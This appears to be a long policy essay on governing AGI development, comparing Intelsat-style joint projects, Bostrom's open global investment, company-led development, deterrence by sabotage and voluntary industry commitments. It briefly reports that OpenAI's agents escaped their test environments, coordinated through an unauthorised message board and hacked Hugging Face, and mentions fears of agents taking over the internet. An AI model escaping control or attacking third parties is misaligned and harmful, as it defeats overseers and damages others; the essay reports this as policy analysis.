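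Intelsat is a closer match, because satellites were profitable and politically important. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) also makes a good case that Intelsat was built quickly. In August 1962, Congress set up a company to develop the system. The United States and its allies signed an agreement two years later, and the network reached every continent by 1969. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but for fourteen kinds of important decision it needed another 12.5%, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

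To avoid the slowness of committees, Forethought proposes that the United States run the project from day to day and that allies have a say in only a few decisions. But those include when to deploy a model, which could be urgent. Two years of negotiation would also be at least three times as long as the current American lead over China, so talks would have to start well before AGI looked close.

Intelsat's satellites also had much less military value than AGI would. Armed forces built their own satellites for secret messages, but American export rules still made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military systems. Governments could not separate civilian and military uses of AGI so easily, because the same model might design medicines and plan cyberattacks. Forethought suggests giving full access only to a few founding members.

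The United States has not always trusted its allies even with finished AI models. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) describes how Anthropic extended access to its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, in June 2026, the American government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access, though it later relented.

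Intelsat's founders also agreed to renegotiate their initial terms, and in 1973 a permanent agreement capped the American vote at 40%. The United States had promised to renegotiate largely as a concession to the Europeans, in return for quick agreement on initial terms that favoured it. Both sides expected the American technical lead to shrink, so the United States tried to make the initial terms last as long as possible. Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to make a similar bargain over AGI if it expects its lead to grow.

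### A joint project without the leaders

Smaller powers could also develop AI together without the United States or China. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* recommends a partnership among them, with CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. In December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a shared nonprofit laboratory with the European Commission, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). The laboratory is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

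Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, and the participating countries plan to provide 100 million chip-hours of computing a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. The pledge is a small fraction of the $285.9 billion of private investment in American AI. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht calls the European Union's efforts massively underfunded and warns that any serious attempt to reach the frontier would also need protection from American pressure. The new laboratory plans to work in the open, and its founders have not asked anyone else to stop, so if it did reach the frontier, it would add another competitor to the race.

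## The case for leaving development with companies

Supporters of bans, supervised slowdowns and joint projects all assume that governments can agree to hold back where companies cannot. Defenders of company-led development doubt this. Companies mainly want profit, which competitors can earn at the same time and often earn across borders. An American AI company can buy Taiwanese chips, take money from Gulf investors and sell to customers worldwide. Governments also want security, which is harder to share because it depends partly on being stronger than other governments. A government in charge of the most capable AI could use it as a weapon or to control its own people, and other governments would prepare for that.

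In the earlier example, two states preferred to slow down together when a lead was worth 20 to each, but raced when it was worth 60. A company's lead brings it sales, while a state's lead can also bring military power. If putting a state in charge of development raises the value of a lead from 20 to 60, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and an agreement is harder to reach.

Some people who are open to state control accept part of this argument. Herd (2025), in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, thinks state control could be the best of several bad options, because fewer projects would mean fewer chances of a disaster and governments tend to be more patient than companies. But Herd also expects state control to make the race more hostile, since the competitors would be governments with a history of distrust and occasional war.

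### Open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this position into a plan in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a 2025 working paper. One or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by their host government, probably the United States, and people worldwide could buy shares in them. Bostrom thinks the present situation already roughly fits this description, so supporting the model partly means opposing nationalization. The plan is for the years before superintelligence, and Bostrom expects people to need a different one afterwards.

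Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20% per country. Some shares would carry more votes than others. In Bostrom's illustration, an ordinary share has one vote, and shares in the other two classes have 10 and 1,000 votes. Anyone could buy ordinary shares, but the company might sell the more powerful ones only to citizens of countries that had accepted a framework for responsible AI. The United States could then offer voting power in return for help with, say, restricting chip exports.

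The company would also need stronger internal controls than most large corporations have, such as a board that meets more often and has its own resources for oversight. It might become a public benefit corporation, whose directors may put a social purpose ahead of profit. Anthropic is already one. In the *Form S-1* (2026) it filed before selling shares to the public, it says it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

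The host government could block a dangerous training run or product and vet staff to keep out spies. If AI advanced too fast for ordinary lawmaking, the government could place officials inside the company. In return, it would promise not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

Investors would want more than a promise, so Bostrom suggests several ways to make expropriation, a government's seizure of private property, harder. Congress could write the promise into law or a treaty, and the company could keep some of its data centres and model weights abroad. Other countries might also hold keys to the data centres. Suppose nine countries each had a key, and the data centres kept running only while at least four of them sent regular approval signals. At least six countries would then have to withhold their signals to shut the data centres down.

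### Two vetoes

Under this model, either the company or the government could stop a dangerous system, the company by declining to build it and the government by forbidding it. In a state project, only the government could stop it. Bostrom also thinks that splitting power between the two would make dictatorship less likely, especially because a company works more openly than a secret military programme.

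The company's veto is weak if it has competitors, because another company may build whatever it refuses to build. A single company would have a much stronger veto and could pause for safety work without losing its place to an American rival, but it would also have far more power. Bostrom does not choose between one company and several. Giving both the company and the government a veto would not help much if both wanted to rush, for example because they feared China.

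### A fairer share than a state project?

A national project also leaves out most of the world. About 4.2% of people live in the United States, so a purely American project would give everyone else no ownership and no say. Bostrom compares a national project with company ownership using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's company shares, which is also extremely unequal but slightly less so.

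This argument is stronger against an American state project than against one owned by several governments. The nine founding countries in Forethought's design have about 9% of the world's people. If those people all had equal stakes, the coefficient would be about 0.91, the same as for company shares. The United States would have over half the votes in that project, but company shares often carry unequal votes too.

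### What a country would get for 5%

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). At that price, a country would pay $75 billion for 5% of the company.

Suppose Anthropic then made $100 billion a year before tax and paid out everything it could. The US government would take $21 billion at the current federal rate, and the country would get 5% of the remaining $79 billion, or just under $4 billion. The United States would receive more than five times as much without owning any shares. A growing company may also pay no dividends for years, and the country could then make money only if the share price rose.

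The country would get very little control. In *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), Zinner explains that one share held by the seven founders carries 50.1% of the general vote, while all the ordinary shares together carry 49.9%. Amazon and Google own about 28% of the company in shares without a general vote. The country would have about 3.5% of the vote if it bought ordinary shares, and none if it bought the non-voting kind. The founders can choose all three directors elected by the general vote, and a separate trust elects the other four. The country could not elect a director even if every other outside shareholder supported its candidate.

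A country that owned shares in Anthropic would also not receive the model's weights, a right to inspect its training, or a guarantee that it could keep using the model. Owning shares would not have preserved a country's access when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026. The founders' share makes Anthropic an extreme case, but a 5% stake would not win a board seat against a united majority in an ordinary company either.

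### Would shares stop a race?

Bostrom hopes that foreign owners would have less reason to race against the company or sabotage it. A country that bombed one of the company's data centres would damage its own investment, and some of its richest and most powerful citizens might lose money too. He thinks shares alone would not persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects, but might make those projects smaller or less urgent.

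Suppose that, in the worked example, each state owned 20% of the other's leading AI company, the most Bostrom's illustrative limit would allow, and a lead was still worth 60. Even if all of that value was profit, the winner would keep 48 and the loser would get 12.

| One state's choice | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 70 | −18 |
| Race | 88 | 0 |

Without the shares, racing against a state that slowed was worth 100, and slowing alone was worth −30. The shares bring both numbers closer to zero, but each state still does better by racing unless the states own more than half of each other's companies. If a lead were worth 35, a 20% stake would be enough to change this, because racing ahead would bring the winner 40 + 28 = 68, compared with 70 from slowing together. Shares could therefore change a close decision, but they could not outweigh a very valuable lead, and they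 don't reduce a lead's military value.

State investors already own shares in American AI companies. Fortune (2026) lists the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi among Anthropic's backers. Fitzgerald reports in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026) that the sale came as a delegation from the United Arab Emirates was seeking closer ties with American firms. Bostrom wants this kind of relationship, but none of these countries is America's main rival in AI.

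Chinese investors would be the hardest to include. American officials can block a foreign investment, or limit a foreign owner's votes and access to information. Bostrom concedes that investors from countries on bad terms with the United States might need special permission. The American government seems to be moving away from including China. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that future American rules could stop it from serving customers linked to China.

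### One Western project or several

Most plans for state control would involve merging competing companies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines such a merger in the West and concludes that it is very unclear whether it would help. The paper's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

Merging Western companies into one project would reduce racing among them, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulators could slow separate companies down without merging them. Competition also has some safety benefits. Companies look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to make safer products if customers can tell the difference.

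The effect on the race with China is harder to predict, but Forethought thinks a single Western project would probably intensify it. If the West combined its chips, it might get further ahead and have more time to pause before building superintelligence. But a single project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China could respond by merging its own companies, perhaps more efficiently, or by blockading Taiwan to slow the Americans down. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it hard to stop when superintelligence was close.

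A merged project would be harder to steal from, because it would have government security and fewer separate systems to protect, but it would also be a more attractive target. Forethought therefore expects a merger to do more to protect models from criminals and smaller states than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying. The government could also provide strong security for several companies, or require it, without merging them.

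A single project also raises a concern about power. Competing companies have experts who might notice that a rival had trained its AI to be secretly loyal to someone, and they have to sell good models to the public to keep their customers. A single project would face neither pressure and would work closely with the president. Its founders could promise that it would let outsiders check its work and would sell access to its models, but the project could break those promises once it was powerful enough. Companies have a more dependable reason to keep selling their best models, because they would lose money to competitors if they stopped.

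Forethought's conclusion depends on whether concentrated power seems a worse danger than AI with the wrong goals. It puts the chance of catastrophe from such AI below 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher might accept more concentrated power in exchange for less racing. Forethought later tentatively preferred a joint project with several governments, which would share power more widely than a purely American merger.

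### Shareholders and everyone else

Selling shares more widely does not make a company pay for the harm it does to others. Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor can accept that risk for a chance of profit, but most of the people who would die are not investors. Supporters of a treaty want to stop the race between AI companies. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz concludes from the same document that Anthropic will not slow down alone, and that it believes it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI.

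Bostrom relies on the host government to control these risks, but that government would still have little reason to protect foreigners, so the model leaves the problem between countries mostly unchanged. Bostrom says governments could add an international agreement to the model. A company-led system with an enforceable treaty would answer much of this objection, but most of the protection would then come from the treaty.

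Wealth would also decide who had influence. Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and that the richest 1% own almost half the world's wealth. He answers that a national project would probably give poor people even less, and that governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf. The founders and early investors would still make enormous fortunes, even though some critics think they made the world less safe. The host government could tax those fortunes, but a tax high enough to satisfy the critics might look like the expropriation the government had promised to avoid.

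### Can a government promise to leave companies alone?

The more successful the company, the more tempting it would be to seize. Bostrom thinks an AGI company may be easier to nationalize than a weapons manufacturer, because it would employ few people for its size and voters might blame it for lost jobs. One Congress also cannot stop a later one from repealing an ordinary law. Foreign data centres and kill switches would be more reliable than such a law, but a company that had moved out of reach of expropriation might also be out of reach of a safety regulator.

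Recent events offer some support to both sides. The government cut off Anthropic's foreign customers in June, and it had also labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its AI. In August a federal court ruled that this label was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The ruling offers some protection to a company that refuses the government, but it took a lawsuit, and judges might defer more if the government claimed that AGI was about to decide a war.

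Herd thinks governments will probably take control once they see AGI as a route to power. They could do this without nationalizing anything, first by asking companies for informal updates and later by using existing laws on military technology to demand much more. Forethought replies that heavy government involvement is different from a single state project, and the United States does buy most of its weapons from private firms. But the US government is those firms' main customer and controls whom they can sell to. If AI companies end up in the same position, China will have almost as much reason to fear them as to fear a government laboratory, and most of the advantage of private ownership will be gone.

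### Evidence that would help

Earlier technology races do not settle whether states race harder than companies, because governments tend to take over technologies that already look like weapons. The nuclear arms race was far more dangerous than the competition to sell computers, but the danger may have come more from the bomb itself than from the fact that governments were building it.

A rival's reaction to a change of control would be more informative. If the United States merged its AI companies and China responded by starting a crash programme or stealing more models, the case for leaving development with companies would be stronger. The case for state control would be stronger if China carried on as before, or if the merged project used a larger lead to pause. The most useful evidence for Bostrom's model would be a rival government buying a large stake and then scaling back its own AI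 project. A forced sale of foreign shares during a crisis would be strong evidence against the model.

Forethought also says it would be more favourable to a merger if evidence showed that only a single project could protect its models from theft, that regulation could not stop Western companies from racing recklessly, or that China had too few chips to respond. Governments could investigate the first possibility now by hiring expert teams to try to steal models from the companies and from a government laboratory under similar conditions.

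## The case for staying ahead instead of signing

Bostrom's plan allows for an international agreement, but others would keep AI development in private hands and sign nothing that limits it. The US government objects to putting AI under an international authority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants democracies to get well ahead and then negotiate from a position of strength. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of sabotage could restrain every country without a treaty.

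### The American objection to central control

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". The United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council*, a machine transcript, continues "in global governance of AI", while Axios (2025) printed "and global governance". Kratsios was rejecting only central control if he said "in", but global governance of any kind if he said "and".

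The argument has three premises: AI will shape every country's wealth and security; broad regulation stifles innovation and concentrates power, making it easier to use AI for tyranny; and talk of existential risk is an ideological fixation that hinders progress. Kratsios concluded that sovereign nations should govern AI themselves, preferably using American technology. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* also links the American position to doubts about large-scale risks. Someone who takes those risks seriously can therefore accept the first two premises and still want a treaty.

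The administration's language first became broader in 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and added that bureaucracy and centralized control would hurt AI adoption. In June, State Department official Jacob Helberg offered partnerships among free-market economies instead, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Borenstein's *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026) reports that President Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Trump used the term "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI in general.

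The next day, Kratsios was more careful. He warned the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). His wording implies that dialogue itself is acceptable. That week the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States had proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. But in November the United States and the European Union objected to a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. A UN committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

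So the government became more willing to deal directly with China, but no more willing to give authority to an international body. An incident channel is compatible with everything Kratsios said in 2025, because each country can still build what it likes. His objection is stronger against a single world laboratory such as MAGIC than against Plan A, which has no global regulator.

### If the risk is small

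For someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, a treaty mostly means giving up growth and better medicine. By the earlier calculation, if superintelligence would prevent a tenth of all deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. Someone who puts the whole risk at 0.05% would reject the delay even if it removed the risk.

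Kratsios compares AI to nuclear power, which he thinks fear held back for decades. Trump compares the warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, and says the same people predicted that everyone would be dead in twelve years. Borenstein traces that prediction to a 2018 UN report about the danger of passing 1.5°C of warming. Even if the climate forecasts had been wrong, that would be weak evidence about AI. Some of the people warning about AI also run the companies that build it.

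Kratsios also argues that a focus on safety entrenches incumbents. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, similarly notes that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the testing rules that Anthropic and OpenAI favour. A ban could protect them even more, because under MIRI's treaty the leading companies could keep selling models they had already trained above the limit, but no newcomer could train a model to match them. Governments could reduce this advantage by taxing the incumbents or making them license their models, though neither would restore the competition that Kratsios wants.

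On the day he met Xi Jinping in September, Trump posted, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Prosecution can deter fraud or hacking, and a court can order compensation, but neither would help after a disaster that killed everyone.

A smaller incident that summer offers some support to both sides. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The incident shows that developers can lose control of agents for a time, though people recovered from this one. Roytburg reports that safeguards on closed American models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to use them in its defence, so its staff used an open Chinese model instead. A treaty that restricted open models might have left the staff without that model.

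A sceptic should worry more if agents escaped again and skilled people with good tools could not stop them, or if developers' precautions failed more often as models improved. If successive, more capable models stayed under control, that would support the sceptic, though it could not rule out a first failure in a still more capable model.

### A lead for democracies

Amodei takes the risk of catastrophe seriously but thinks a general slowdown would fail. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer a growing group of countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. Eventually, even its strongest adversaries would be better off if they stopped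 competing and accepted the same offer.

*The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) adds the case against waiting for a treaty. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Within a few years, AI could give whoever controls it overwhelming military power and the means to run a permanent dictatorship.
2. If democracies stopped, authoritarian states would continue, and nobody could enforce a promise to stop.
3. Advanced chips are the main bottleneck, and China is several years behind in making them in large numbers.

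Amodei concludes that democracies should refuse to sell China chips or the machines to make them. That would slow China down and give democracies a buffer, and they could use some of that time to build AI more carefully.

He does support some agreements. In September 2026 he asked the Security Council for narrow ones, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and for ways to check that countries keep their commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also wanted common tests for dangerous models and a system for reporting serious incidents. If checking became reliable, the second premise would be much weaker.

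Amodei also has a commercial interest in the policy, since chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. That is a reason to examine the argument closely, but it does not make the argument wrong.

### Would anyone use the lead for safety?

A country can keep its lead during a pause in which its leading company loses its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading American company is two months ahead of the second, which is two months ahead of the third, and that the third is four months ahead of the best Chinese company. The first is then eight months ahead of China. If it stopped for six months of safety testing, the second company would catch up after two months and the third after four, while the best Chinese company would still be two months behind it at the end.

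If the US government made all three companies stop for six months, the leader would still be two months ahead of China. So Amodei's buffer depends on American regulation or an agreement among the companies. Without either, the companies are likely to use most of the buffer to race each other. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's filing to investors that it will not slow down alone, and the current US government considers a focus on safety a mistake.

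The amount of time that chip controls provide is also uncertain. China's models lag by months, not years, because its developers have offset some of the chip shortage with better methods, distillation and chips outside China. Supporters of the controls can reply that the gap would be smaller without them, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

Amodei's case would be much stronger if tighter controls widened the gap and American companies spent longer testing each model. If testing times kept shrinking despite the wider gap, he would have reason to doubt that a lead makes companies more cautious.

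### The chip rule before Shenzhen

Chinese companies can use chips without importing them by renting them over the internet from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. On 16 November 2026, two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen to meet Xi, the US Commerce Department moved to stop this. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) describes two main changes. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion to China. Data centres anywhere also need an American licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China.

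China condemned the rule and threatened countermeasures. It had some leverage, because its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. But the talks went ahead. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that the chip dispute remained unresolved.

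Supporters of bargaining from strength can point out that the rule did not drive China away. Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests in September, so the United States has something China badly wants. In November the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told China Money Network that Beijing needed to "negotiate night and day" to stop further controls.

But export controls are useful in a negotiation only if the United States is willing to relax them. A negotiator might offer chips in return for inspections of Chinese data centres. Amodei wants to withhold chips during the years that matter most, which would rule out that trade. He and the negotiator can both support the controls now, but they would disagree as soon as China made a serious offer.

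The rule also gave China a reason to doubt American promises. If Trump promised to relax controls and an agency then tightened them, Chinese leaders might reasonably wonder whether his promises would hold. Garcia Herrero said officials in Beijing blamed the rule on divisions within the administration. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) describes such divisions over chip sales and says Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room earlier that month.

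America's partners may also wonder whether they can depend on it for computing power. In February, Kratsios praised Trump for repealing a system that put countries such as India in a supposed second tier, and told partners that American AI infrastructure would be theirs to control. Nine months later, five countries faced new licensing requirements. Governments that want dependable access may now be more willing to buy from China, which would weaken the coalition Amodei hopes to build.

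So far, talks have gone ahead despite the controls, but the controls have not produced a known Chinese concession on AI development. China gives up little by promising to cooperate, so an offer of inspections in exchange for chips would be much better evidence that bargaining from strength works. If China ended the AI talks because of the controls, or made lifting them a condition for discussing limits, the critics would have the stronger case.

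### Deterrence by sabotage

Military superiority for one side, as Amodei proposes, could also frighten the other into attacking. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from this danger in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue as follows:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could overpower every other state. If it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger.
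2. Its rivals would therefore see its project as a threat to their survival, whether or not it succeeded.
3. They could sabotage the project fairly easily.
4. A state that expects sabotage has little to gain from trying to dominate the others.

They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other would retaliate. They think it already describes the position of the great powers. A rival would begin by spying on the project. It might then recruit an insider to corrupt the training data, or have hackers secretly make the model worse. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on the power supply or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centre.

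In the earlier worked example, when a lead was worth 60, a state got 100 from racing while its rival slowed and 70 if both slowed. If successful sabotage would take away the lead and destroy data centres worth another 40, the racing state would be left with nothing. It would therefore prefer to slow if it thought the chance of successful sabotage was above 30%.

That chance depends on three others. If the rival has a 50% chance of noticing the project in time, a 70% chance of daring to act if it notices, and an 80% chance of succeeding if it acts, the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 28%, and the state would race. If the chance of noticing rose to 60%, the overall chance would be about 34%, and the state would hold back. These numbers are invented, but they show how much deterrence depends on good intelligence.

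Large data centres are hard to hide, which supports Hendrycks and colleagues' argument. A better training method is much easier to conceal, and companies often have stronger models than the ones they release. Spies might discover both, but a state could not count on its own spies succeeding or its rival's failing.

The red line is also unclear. Hendrycks and colleagues are especially worried about AI that rapidly improves AI with little human involvement. American companies already do some of their research this way, and there is no clear point at which this becomes an attempt at dominance. With nuclear weapons, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, but under MAIM it has to attack first. It would have incomplete information about an AI that does not yet exist, so it might act on a false alarm or wait too long.

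A rival might also be afraid to carry out the threat against a nuclear power. It might stick to hacking, and the other side could repair the damage and learn to resist further attacks. Sabotage also destroys equipment more easily than knowledge, so a project might resume in a few months, better hidden than before.

To reduce these dangers, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them to avoid mistakes. But a shared understanding of what would provoke an attack, backed by some inspection, is already close to an agreement. MIRI's treaty contains a similar threat of force, along with written limits and inspectors. MAIM differs in practice because it could begin without signatures and would not require either country to stop ordinary AI development.

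Discovering that foreign spies had missed a powerful secret project for a year would be strong evidence against relying on MAIM. So would a small act of sabotage that led to military retaliation. If a state stopped a dangerous project after a private warning, Hendrycks and colleagues would have a good example of deterrence working, though outsiders might not learn of it for decades.

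## Can companies restrain themselves together?

If AI companies could agree to go more slowly, governments would have less need for a treaty, and the case for leaving AI development to companies would be much stronger. Companies have made joint safety promises since 2023, so there is now a record to judge.

### When competitors cooperate

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, treats careful development as a collective action problem, like the one faced by the two shop owners who wanted Sundays off.

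Suppose a company thinks there is a chance *p* that its rival will be careful. Let *a* be the company's payoff if both are careful, *b* if it is careful alone, *c* if it is careless while its rival is careful, and *d* if both are careless. Being careful is the better choice when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

Five things therefore make cooperation more likely: more trust (*p*), a bigger shared gain (*a*), a smaller loss from being exploited (*b*), a smaller gain from exploiting the other (*c*), and a worse result when nobody is careful (*d*).

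The earlier example of two states also works for two companies. When a lead was worth 20, a company got 70 if both slowed, −30 if only it slowed, 60 if only its rival slowed, and 0 if neither did. Slowing made sense only if *p*, the probability that the rival would slow, was above 75%. Now suppose outside inspectors would quickly reveal that the rival had not slowed, so that the company could speed up again after losing 10 instead of 30. Slowing is then better when 70*p* − 10(1 − *p*) is more than 60*p*, or when *p* is above 50%, so inspection can help even if it doesn't make either company more honest.

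Companies that deal with each other repeatedly also find it easier to cooperate, because each can stop cooperating if another breaks a promise. Close competition makes cooperation harder, since a small advantage can decide who comes first.

Other industries have tried to police themselves. American nuclear operators have an institute that inspects their plants and spreads good practice. Chemical companies have a programme called Responsible Care. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because the government's nuclear regulator can monitor it and impose real penalties, which nobody could do under the chemical scheme.

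### Promises from 2023 to 2025

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House, including to test models before release, share information about risks and protect unreleased weights. Nine more companies joined over the next year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all sixteen on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The average for protecting weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A company with good but secret security would score badly on this measure, so the result is better evidence of poor disclosure than of poor security.

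Unlike the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments of May 2024 required companies, at least on paper, to stop developing a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. The signatories also promised to publish their safety policies by a summit in Paris the following February. Twenty companies had signed by then, but in March 2025 the evaluation group METR could find only twelve with published policies. That August, sixty British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its promises, and the dispute ended there because no independent body could rule on it.

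The companies have done better at sharing information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on common safety practices, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 the members agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A company can warn a competitor about a new attack without falling behind, but the forum cannot order a member to delay a model.

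### Anthropic withdraws its promise to stop

Anthropic had made the clearest promise of this kind. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, it sorted models into safety levels and promised to pause training or delay a release if its safeguards were not ready for the next level. OpenAI and Google published similar policies within a year. Anthropic withdrew the commitment in the third version of its policy, in early 2026. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a highly critical review, describes the changes.

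| | Earlier policy | Third version |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model without adequate safeguards | Forbidden | Possible if competitors are close |
| Test of safety | Requirements for each safety level | A "strong argument" that the risk is low |
| Staying ready to pause | Required | Dropped |
| Regular reports on overall risk | Not required | Every three to six months |
| Approval when competitors' risks weigh heavily in the decision | Chief executive and safety officer | Also the board and Anthropic's oversight trust |

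Anthropic reasoned that the world might become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards. It still intends to hold to its standard if it has a significant lead, and at least to match competitors whose safeguards are strong. But Mowshowitz points out that the policy includes no commitment for the most likely case, in which a close rival has weaker safeguards. Anthropic also judges its own arguments and can change the policy at any time.

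OpenAI had already written a similar exception into its policy in April 2025, allowing it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Conditional promises can support cooperation, since each company knows its restraint helps keep the others restrained. But each company decides for itself whether a rival has been careless, and it has a commercial reason to decide that the rival has.

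Amodei is more hopeful that a company's voluntary example can influence others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices attract staff and customers, and competitors then copy those practices. He writes that when new employees told other companies they had turned them down because of a particular safety practice at Anthropic, those companies soon became interested in it too. The spread of scaling policies after 2023 fits this account. It is less clear that the same pressure could make a company hold back a profitable model, and Anthropic's own policy no longer relies on it for that.

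### "Dario is right"

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, but not to stop training. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two for safety work, before models reached critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger.

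His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, governments would seek agreements with China and other authoritarian states.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development, and that evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their proposal was either an attempt to capture regulators or an election stunt.

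These statements required little of the companies, because nobody said how much to slow down or when to start. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A company further back, like Musk's, could also gain if the leaders slowed down. Altman offered to give up more. He said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do, though it was still reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

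The evaluators are the most concrete result. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that they would have offices, badges and company laptops, and that Altman promised OpenAI would admit them too. By November, Anthropic had begun working with some evaluators. If they can report what they find, they could help solve the trust problem in the example above, though the companies do not yet have a joint limit for them to check.

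### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

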